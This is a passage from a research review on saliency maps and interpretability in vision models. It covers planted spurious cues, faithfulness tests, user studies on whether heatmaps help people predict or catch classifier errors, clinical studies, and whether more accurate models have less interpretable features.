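An experimenter who builds a shortcut into the training data knows what a good explanation should reveal. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category, so that a network could recognise the category by the added cue.

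To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images it had assigned to other categories and counted how often its answer switched to the category linked to the cue. They called a network "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue. This check is an intervention and needed no saliency map.

They then examined four kinds of map, including gradients and integrated gradients. When a picture contained the tag or the stripes, the maps of the spurious networks marked them. But the maps of normal networks, which ignored these features, often marked them too, so a highlighted tag didn't necessarily mean that the network relied on it. The blur was much harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it; a heatmap can show that the background matters, but not that its blurriness does.

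The problem is harder to detect when a user doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at pictures without it. A map cannot highlight a tag that isn't there, so the user would have to notice something odd about the rest of the map. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no reliable warning, but their similarity scores support this only partly. On the hand X-rays, the spurious and normal networks' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which counts as weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. The maps did differ, but the difference wouldn't lead a user to look for a tag, and a user would rarely have a normal network for comparison.

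The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some of the participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings of the spurious classifier:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
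| SmoothGrad, a saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Training images with the most influence | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only TCAV led people to clearly reject the spurious classifier, and only after a warning. TCAV measures how strongly a chosen concept affects the output, so the user has to name the suspected cue first. SmoothGrad lowered the spurious classifier's ratings from 4 to 3, while people who saw the normal classifier's SmoothGrad maps rated it 4. This suggests some doubt about the spurious classifier, but not a clear rejection.

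*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations in a different way and argues that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts after all, so the failure is not proved for every method. Still, a user who finds nothing suspicious in a set of maps has only weak evidence that there is no shortcut.

### Changing internal features

All of these tests change the picture and observe the model's answer, but the model could give the same answer by using different internal features. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, showed that this can make insertion scores misleading. They optimised masks directly for insertion score. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the resulting maps scored 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM, but they were fragmented and noisy.

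To find out how the model had reached its answers, the researchers first ran it on the complete picture. They switched off channels (feature maps) in a late layer one by one, each time choosing the channel whose loss lowered the probability of the answer most, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with these channels still off. With $A$ for the normal insertion score and $A_{-S}$ for the score without the channels, they calculated

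$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

For the established methods in the main comparison, $\rho$ on ResNet-50 was between 0.38 and 0.46, so more than half of the score disappeared. For the optimised maps, $\rho$ was 0.82, so their high insertion score depended mostly on features that had not supported the original answer. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed the scores, so the effect depended on which channels were switched off. For 97.1% of the categories tested, the optimisation even made ResNet-50 classify a completely black picture as the requested category, because the mask itself created a pattern that the network responded to.

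Intervening inside the model has the same problem as using black patches, because setting a channel to zero can create an internal state that never occurs with real pictures. The test also worked less well on a vision transformer, where the researchers hid patches instead of channels and the optimised maps had a $\rho$ of 0.45, about the same as two established methods.

Activation patching, a less disruptive method, copies an internal state from the model's run on one picture into its run on another. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses photographs and their mirror images, with questions whose answer is "left" or "right". Suppose the answer is "left" for the original and "right" for the mirror image. If copying one layer's state from the mirrored run into the original run changes the answer to "right", that state carried information about the side.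 Both pictures are realistic, and the researchers keep only pairs for which the model answers both versions correctly. But the patched run mixes states from two pictures, so the resulting internal state may not be natural.

### A practical sequence

Someone with an accurate model and a saliency map can combine these methods. For example, they might suspect that a network that detects pneumonia relies on the letter beside the patient's shoulder, as the COVID-19 models did.

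1. **State the suspected cue and what the map implies.** The claim might be that the style of the letter affects the score. Write down, before any editing, how brightly the map marks the letter in each X-ray.
2. **Change only that cue.** Replace the letter with one from a hospital where pneumonia is more common or less common. As a control, replace it with another letter in the original style, so that both edits leave the same traces.
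3. **Measure the change in the output.** Subtract the effect of the control edit from the effect of the misleading one, over many X-rays. An average can hide a large effect on a few patients, so look at the individual changes too.
4. **Compare the result with the map.** If the map is a useful guide, the score should change most in the X-rays where it marked the letter most brightly. Edit some regions that the map left dark as well, since a map that marks everything would otherwise pass.

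If replacing the letter changes the score but the map was dark there, the map missed evidence that mattered. The result is harder to interpret if the map was bright at the letter but replacing it has no effect. The map may have highlighted something the network doesn't use, or the network may have found the same information elsewhere, such as at the edge of the film. Changing both areas together would help to distinguish these explanations.

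The sequence tests one cue, on one set of pictures, with one kind of edit, so a map that passes may still be wrong about another cue. A change in the score also doesn't show that the cue is a shortcut, because the model might be using it legitimately, for instance to correct for the exposure of the film.

The main limitation of this sequence is that it can only test cues someone has already thought of. Sorting heatmaps into groups helped Lapuschkin and colleagues notice the strips at the edges of aeroplane photographs, and automated systems can now also propose cues. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that suggests a cue, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises the suggestion when the model's scores don't match it. Using the agent, they found that CLIP, a network trained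 to match images with captions, recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

Li and colleagues also tested the agent on 130 models with planted cues of 18 kinds, and it did better when it could check and revise its conclusions. These models were detectors whose scores dropped whenever a second detector failed to find the planted cue, so they may be easier to diagnose than a network that has learned its own shortcut. The agent can only find cues that it can describe in words and that an image generator can draw, such as classrooms and crosswalks. It probably can't find the scattered pixels and faint patterns that are enough for some networks to classify a picture.

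## Do maps help people predict a model or catch its errors?

Maps help people predict a model's answers when those answers depend on something visible and separate from the object, such as the snow behind a wolf. They have helped much less for judging whether a particular answer is right, and have sometimes made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

The tests of faithfulness in the previous sections don't involve people looking at the maps. Suppose a network tells two breeds of dog apart by how tightly the hair on their ears curls. A faithful map marks the ears in every picture. A person looking at it learns where the evidence is but can't predict the network's next answer, because the map marks the same place for both breeds. A sensible-looking map can also mislead. If the network names the wrong breed and the map marks the dog's head, the person may take the map as a reason to believe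 the answer.

Researchers measure how useful maps are in two main ways. In a prediction study, people learn from examples and then predict the model's answers to new pictures, including its mistakes. In an acceptance study, people see a picture and the model's answer, with or without a map, and decide whether the answer is correct. These tasks require different knowledge. Someone who knows that a network calls every dog on snow a wolf can predict its answers to such pictures, but must also be able to tell a husky from a wolf to catch its errors.

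### Predicting the model's answers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online for a prediction study. After screening, 723 remained in the three main experiments. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the network's answers, usually with maps, and then predicted its answers to seven new pictures without maps. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map could give away an answer without teaching people anything about the model. One group never saw maps, and another saw maps of whatever stood out in the picture, computed without the network, in case any heatmap made people more attentive.

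The three experiments used different networks and pictures:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of its answers in the study were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help.
- **Leaves.** The leaves came from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape.
- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** A standard ImageNet network often confused the two species, and again half of its answers were wrong.

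The table gives the share of the network's answers that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no map:

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map computed without the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85%* | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83%* | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74%* | 85%* | 56% |
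| Occlusion (covering parts of the picture) | 75%* | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82%* | 83% | 54% |

Colin and colleagues define a map's utility as people's accuracy after training with it, divided by their accuracy after training without it. For Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, this gives

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{82.5}{61.6} \approx 1.34$$

The best method depended on the task. The plain gradient was among the weakest for the wolves and among the best for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

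A visible, localised shortcut is the easiest to identify from a map because its location almost reveals the model's rule. If the map highlights the snow and not the animal, the reader needs no further detail about the snow. The shortcut is also easy to name and recurs across pictures, so a few examples are enough. The copyright tag on the horse photographs had the same advantages. These advantages disappear when the pictures readers inspect don't contain the shortcut, as in the experiments with planted hospital tags.

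With the foxes, a map might mark the ears of both species without showing which property of the ears mattered. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is why the maps failed. They found that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two categories looked more alike. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. The network's mistakes on foxes may not follow any rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples.

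### Accepting or rejecting an answer

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports an acceptance study of 320 people without special training and 11 machine learning experts. Participants saw a picture with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best preserves the model's score. Others saw a map from a salient-object detector, a separate network that marks the main object and uses no information from the classifier. Another group saw the three training pictures of the predicted category that were most similar to the test picture.

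The participants without special training judged either ordinary ImageNet pictures or pictures of 120 dog breeds. The network had classified a third of the pictures correctly and a third wrongly, and the researchers had manipulated the remaining third to make it fail. The table gives the share of correct decisions:

| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
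| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar pictures helped most, although their advantage over extremal perturbation was not significant. They helped partly because people could compare them with the image being classified and see that the label was wrong. When the network labelled a bee-eater a lorikeet, for example, the similar pictures showed lorikeets with blue and orange plumage, which the bee-eater lacked. A heatmap often just marked the bird, whether the label was right or wrong.

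On the dog pictures, people judged the labels significantly less accurately with extremal perturbation or the similar pictures than with no explanation, while Grad-CAM made no significant difference. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have been right more often than any of the groups. Explanations tended to make people accept wrong labels on the manipulated dog pictures.

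Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unmanipulated pictures with the network's natural mix of correct and incorrect labels, most of which are correct. They compared people with an automatic rule that accepts a label if the network's confidence is above a threshold. On ImageNet, this rule was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw maps reached roughly 87–89%. Salient-object maps gave a similar gain, so we can't attribute the benefit to information about what the classifier used. The maps may have made people look at the object more carefully or reject more labels.

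On the dog images, people shown maps scored about 76%, below the automatic rule's 81.1%. People shown only the confidence score also did worse than the rule, so most of this gap can't be attributed to the maps. Only the group shown similar training pictures beat the rule, at 82.9%.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers a general account of how adding a person can lower accuracy. Let $\ell_H$ and $\ell_A$ be the strength of the person's and the AI's evidence, measured as log-likelihood ratios, and let $w_H$ and $w_A$ be the weights that the person gives them. The decision depends on the sign of

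$$w_H\,\ell_H + w_A\,\ell_A$$

Suppose the network's evidence favours its label by 3 to 1, so $\ell_A \approx 1.1$, while the person's impression counts against it by 1.5 to 1, so $\ell_H \approx -0.4$. With equal weights, the sum is 0.7 and the person accepts the label. If the person gives their own impression three times the weight, the sum is −0.1 and they reject it. The weights can also be wrong when the person and the network have both relied on the same blurred muzzle and the person counts it as two independent pieces of evidence.

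A persuasive heatmap can lead people to give the network's answer more weight without giving them evidence about whether it is right. Heatmaps would help people catch errors only if maps for wrong answers looked different from maps for right ones.

### Can people see an error in the map?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 19 studies with 950 online participants. In the agreement task, people saw a picture and one explanation and judged whether the model's prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the answer they thought was correct. The main tests used bird species with the names hidden, so people had to rely on the explanations.

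Besides Grad-CAM, the study included the patch-based BagNet and two models that compare parts of a picture with typical parts from training pictures. These are ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges the comparisons in a decision tree. The table gives the results for birds:

| | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct | True species chosen when the model was right | True species chosen when the model was wrong |
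|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

With Grad-CAM, people believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. If half the predictions had been wrong, they would have judged about 53% of all predictions accurately, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. People may also have agreed by default, since they had little to disagree with when they saw only a single heatmap and no species name.

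The distinction task makes it harder for people to agree with the model by default. People with Grad-CAM maps chose the true species 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but hardly more often than the 25% expected from guessing when it was wrong. When asked instead which species the model had predicted, they chose correctly for 53.6% of its wrong predictions. The maps therefore contained information about the model's prediction even when they gave almost no help in finding the right answer.

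*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* treats models like ProtoPNet unfairly, because it doesn't show people how strong each match is and asks them for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts. This objection weakens the comparison between methods but doesn't explain the poor results with Grad-CAM.

### A more faithful explanation in a new test

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (November 2026) adapted the *HIVE* tasks for a new vision transformer, IsoPartFormer. The model divides the bird into parts and processes each part, and each pair of parts, separately, so that attention can't mix evidence across the whole bird. The final score is the exact sum of the contributions from the parts and pairs. The contribution shown for a part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, compared with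 at most 0.34 for the competing part-based models.

Thirty-three people took part in the pilot study, and each saw all four kinds of explanation:

| | Chose the true species from four | Chose the model's answer from four | Judged whether a prediction was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |

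The last column averages people's accuracy on correct and wrong predictions, so guessing would give 50%. IsoPartFormer was best for anticipating the model, but Grad-CAM was best for judging whether a prediction was correct. These differences are uncertain. For choosing the true species, IsoPartFormer's advantage over Grad-CAM could easily be chance (p = 0.81). For judging correctness, the 95% intervals overlap, at 44% to 63% for IsoPartFormer and 56% to 73% for Grad-CAM.

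People could see the explanations while predicting the model's answer, unlike in the study by Colin and colleagues. A high score may therefore mean that an explanation reveals the answer, not that people could predict the model without it. The part-based explanations also belong to different models, and some models' mistakes may be easier to notice than others'. The pilot had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the four helped. Still, it gives no sign that the large gain in faithfulness made errors easier to catch.

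### Trust

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, measured whether people trusted a model when they should. They divided 180 students into nine groups, eight that got different kinds of explanation and one that got none. The students first saw a bird classifier's predictions and then judged which pictures it would get right. Justified positive trust is the share of the classifier's correct answers that students expected to be correct, and justified negative trust is the share of its errors that they expected.

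The study used a CNN and five saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, LRP and SmoothGrad, rather than a transformer's attention weights, despite its title. None of the saliency methods significantly improved either kind of trust over no explanation. People did better with the concept-based method TCAV and with explanations of how a picture would have to change to get a different answer. They rated these two 7.2 to 7.4 out of 9 for usefulness, and the saliency maps 1.5 to 2.1.

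The study had only about 20 students per group and could have missed a moderate benefit, so it supports a narrower conclusion than the one in its title. In another test, students used explanations to rate the reliability of three networks of different quality. Saliency maps again gave no advantage over no explanation.

Other users like maps more than these students did. Participants in the *HIVE* studies said they would switch from a model with explanations to one without them only if the second were more accurate, on average by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as driving. They said this even though the explanations had done little to help them notice errors. They also lowered their ratings of their own understanding after learning how they had scored.

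### Automatic scores and human benefit

Running a user study takes time, so most developers judge a new map method by an automatic score. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores, which measure how well a map matches a box people drew around the object, with the accuracy of people's decisions. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. Kim and colleagues also found correlations near zero between similar scores and people's confidence in a prediction.

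People can usually find the object without a map, so it makes sense that a map that highlights it accurately adds little. However, Nguyen and colleagues used only correctly classified pictures for this comparison, so their correlations don't show whether the scores predict how well people catch errors.

Those scores measure location. Colin and colleagues tested the deletion score, which measures faithfulness, and found that it was at most weakly related to how useful the maps were to people, and that the relation might be negative. Some methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful. Weaknesses in the deletion score may explain part of the mismatch, but even a perfect measure of faithfulness would not show whether people can understand the map.

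*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß et al., 2024) compared people and a network by giving them the same fragments of pictures. Each fragment showed the most important 5% of a picture, with the rest blacked out. Two kinds of fragment came from people, who had either looked at the important areas or outlined them. The other two came from maps of a ResNet-152, made with Grad-CAM or with XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over connected regions.

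In the stricter of two experiments, 24 people saw a word such as "desert" and then a fragment, and decided whether they matched. The alternative was always similar, such as a wheat field for a desert. The ResNet had to name the scene from 365 categories, and the researchers counted its answer as correct if the right category was among its top five. Each cell gives people's accuracy followed by the network's:

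| Source of the fragment | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 96%, 35% | 94%, 0% | 87%, 5% |
| Drawn outlines | 96%, 80% | 91%, 0% | 90%, 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 85%, 30% | 94%, 0% | 85%, 15% |
| XRAI | 93%, 50% | 84%, 0% | 81%, 0% |

People and the network both did better with XRAI than with Grad-CAM on lighthouses and windmills, and better with Grad-CAM on landscapes. When people made the fragments, human viewers did about equally well with those based on gaze and those based on drawn outlines, but the network did far better with the outlines. The gaze fragments often consisted of scattered blobs, which people could ignore but which may have hurt the network's performance.

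The results for people and the network agreed only partly on the two map methods, although Müller and colleagues conclude that they largely agreed. The network recognised no rooms from 5% of the picture. When the researchers enlarged the fragments, it did best on rooms with XRAI, the method people had done worst with on rooms. The researchers did not test people on the larger fragments, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

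The landscape result is also weak evidence, because 15% of 20 pictures is only three pictures. Müller and colleagues note that, because everyone saw fragments instead of whole pictures, the study measures which regions are informative, not whether adding a map to a normal picture helps.

### Studies with doctors

Doctors have more relevant knowledge than most online participants, and they might use a map to check a specific finding. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (November 2026) named the heatmap and the confidence level as the most important things for an AI system to display. One said that the heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". A heatmap can justify that confidence only if it accurately shows what the model used, and even then the diagnosis could be wrong.

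Participants in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) rated heatmaps as harder to understand than boxes around the suspicious area, with average scores of 2.73 and 3.67. They also thought heatmaps would slow their diagnoses, but this was a rating, not a measurement of time.

In tests, maps have helped people less than favourable ratings might suggest. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose diagnostic accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised accuracy only to 88.5%, and when the explanations led the neurosurgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

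*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger benefit. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, always first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read about 25% faster. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the same images again.

How much an explanation helps may depend on the doctor's experience and the kind of explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier research in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts saw no significant benefit. It also cites a study in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with explanations based on typical examples.

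*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) provides better evidence that explanations can help. 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both diagnoses, was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI system that explained its diagnoses than with one that didn't. The explanations were detailed and specific to dermatology, so the gain can't be credited to a heatmap alone.

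## Are more capable vision models harder for people to interpret?

People tend to find the internal parts of more accurate vision models somewhat harder to understand, but nobody has shown that this is unavoidable. The largest comparison, which scored 835 models automatically, found a moderate negative correlation between accuracy and interpretability. A 2026 study with human participants concluded that the two are unrelated, but it covered only six models, too few to support that conclusion.

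Interpretability here means how well people can tell what a model's internal parts respond to. A part that responds only to fur is easier to interpret than one that responds to a mixture of fur, wheels and text. This is separate from how useful a heatmap is for judging a single answer, and from how closely a model matches people's clicks, which accurate classifiers do less well.

### Three positions

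Many researchers believe there is a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability. On this view, the best models rely on patterns too complex for people to follow, and restricting a model to simpler patterns makes it less accurate. If so, accuracy and interpretability should be negatively correlated across a large set of models.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that models must trade interpretability for accuracy. Her best evidence comes from data with meaningful columns, such as a person's age and number of past offences. In one example, a model with three rules predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors. For computer vision, she makes the weaker claim that some forms of interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy. She also criticises a well-known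 chart of the trade-off from DARPA, the US military's research agency, because it is not based on data and its axes have no units.

Rudin's position implies that a model can be both accurate and interpretable, but it implies nothing about the average model. If 99 of 100 accurate models were incomprehensible and one was clear, she would still be right, even though accuracy and interpretability could be strongly negatively correlated.

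The stronger claim that accuracy and interpretability are independent implies a correlation near zero, so knowing a model's accuracy would not help predict its interpretability.

In language models, whether interpretability trades off against capability can depend on what is held fixed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained so that most of their weights are zero. Their circuits for simple tasks, meaning the connections a model needs to perform them, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality. Among models of the same size, those with more zeros were more interpretable but less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both interpretability and capability. Interpretability may therefore require more computing power rather than a loss of accuracy. *Understanding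 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that this kind of training needs much more computation than usual, and that the models become hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### Single units in hundreds of models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine vision models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters. The study tested 767 single units, such as the feature maps of a CNN. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

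When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. No model was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, a CNN that was almost a decade old, although the models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. When the examples were artificial images optimised to activate a unit, people did worse on the more accurate models. People's understanding was also limited, as their accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers chose slightly less extreme new images for two of the models.

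Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares the new images with the examples. The program's average score for each model correlated with the human score at 0.98. They used it to test more than 70 million units in 835 models, and the more accurate models tended to be less interpretable, with a correlation between −0.50 and −0.59 (the paper's text and chart give different figures). When they trained a single ResNet-50, its interpretability peaked after the first pass through the training images and then fell as its accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

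This is the best evidence for a negative relation, but the task has a weakness. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range. These images contain almost no information about what activates the unit, so people should have had to guess. They were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT, apparently because they could rule out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples.

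In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT 80%. The ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and the ViT's is 26 points above its own, which puts the ViT ahead. The automatic score also uses the weakly activating examples, so it may have the same weakness.

### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that tries to recover these patterns. It approximates the list of numbers $x$ that the model computes for an image patch as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary:

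$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the pattern for feature $j$, $z_j$ is how strongly the feature is active in the patch, and $b$ is a constant. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective. With $\hat{x}$ for the approximation, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

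The left-hand term penalises errors in the approximation, and the right-hand term penalises using too many features. Colin and colleagues used a variant that keeps the 38 largest values of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. For most of their models, the SAE represented the 768 numbers for each patch using at most 38 of 7,680 possible features.

They trained the SAEs on each model's final representation of about 1.28 million ImageNet images. To compare features with similar roles, they used the same 559 images for every model and, for each image, selected the three features that contributed most to a classifier's answer.

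### Clicking on a feature and describing it

The study covered six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions. All except the smaller ViT-S were about the same size.

For each feature, participants saw an artificial image that activated it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and RISE heatmaps showing where it was active in those photographs. In the clicking task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected to find the feature. The score depends on the heatmap for the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of its pixels that are no brighter than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the heatmap's average brightness. The score is

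$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel of average brightness scores 0.5, and one on the brightest pixel scores 1.

In the description task, participants wrote what they thought the feature represented and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is the CLIP-measured similarity between a description and the relevant parts of the nine photographs, and its chance level is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

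Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people and analysed some 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their quality checks. The table gives the median scores, with the clicking scores multiplied by 100:

| | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
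| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on clicking, plausibility and agreement, but the size of its lead depends on the method used to make the heatmaps. Scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC, shrank ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 from 6.4 points to 1.4 and dropped ViT-S below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The choice of features may also favour the supervised models, because all the features mattered for naming ImageNet categories, and models trained to name categories may represent such features unusually clearly.

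### What predicted interpretability

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the models that went together with their scores. The table gives correlations across the six models, and an asterisk marks those significant at the 5% level:

| | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at outlining objects and surfaces (segmentation) | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
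| Grouping the parts of an object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality of features | 0.91* | 0.99* | 0.82* |
| Broad similarity judgments (THINGS) | 0.84* | 0.85* | 0.85* |
| Fine similarity judgments (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Human alignment | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

A feature is local if its activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, the researchers measured this as

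$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

With four pixels, the heatmap (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. People can point to and name what they see when a feature is active only on a dog's ear, but when it is active over half the picture, they have to guess what the bright areas have in common.

The clicking score and the locality measure both use RISE heatmaps, which might inflate their correlation. The clicking formula would tend to reduce it, however, because a click at the same percentile gets a lower score when the heatmap has a small bright spot. Agreement between descriptions, which is calculated without heatmaps, also correlated with locality. But the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues found almost no relation between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people understood it. They compared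 units within models, while Colin and colleagues compared averages across models, so locality may help to identify which models are easier to understand without predicting which features of a given model people will understand.

The broad similarity judgments concern differences between categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass. Models that agreed more with people on these judgments had more interpretable features. Agreement with people on finer differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, was not related to interpretability. On a second set of broad judgments, the correlations were also positive, at 0.60 to 0.71, but not statistically significant.

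Human alignment did not predict interpretability. This makes sense because alignment concerns which parts of an image a model relies on. A model might rely on a dog's face, as people do, but represent it with features that each combine bits of fur, shadow and outline in a way nobody can describe. With only six models, the data don't rule out a substantial relation, but they show that human alignment is no substitute for testing interpretability.

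### Confidence without understanding

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but the model ranked last for clicking and agreement and second to last for plausibility. Other researchers have held up its features as an example of interpretability, and Colin and colleagues warn that a model can feel more interpretable than it is.

People understood something about DINOv2's features, since their descriptions scored well above chance for plausibility. But their confidence was a poor indicator of which models they understood best, and it differed little between models, from 3.38 to 3.68 on a five-point scale. A researcher who finds a few striking examples clear has not tested whether other people would describe them the same way or could find the feature in a new picture.

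### Do other measures agree?

The ranking of models may depend on how researchers extract and score the features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ViT with DINOv2 and SigLIP using two automatic scores. The first measures the similarity of the images that activate a feature. The second measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity in other images after it uses captions of image patches to infer what the feature responds to. With the same type of SAE that Colin and colleagues used, the ViT scored best on image similarity and worst on prediction for all three image collections. Every model's prediction score was low, at 0.16 or less, and the researchers had checked this method against people on only two features.

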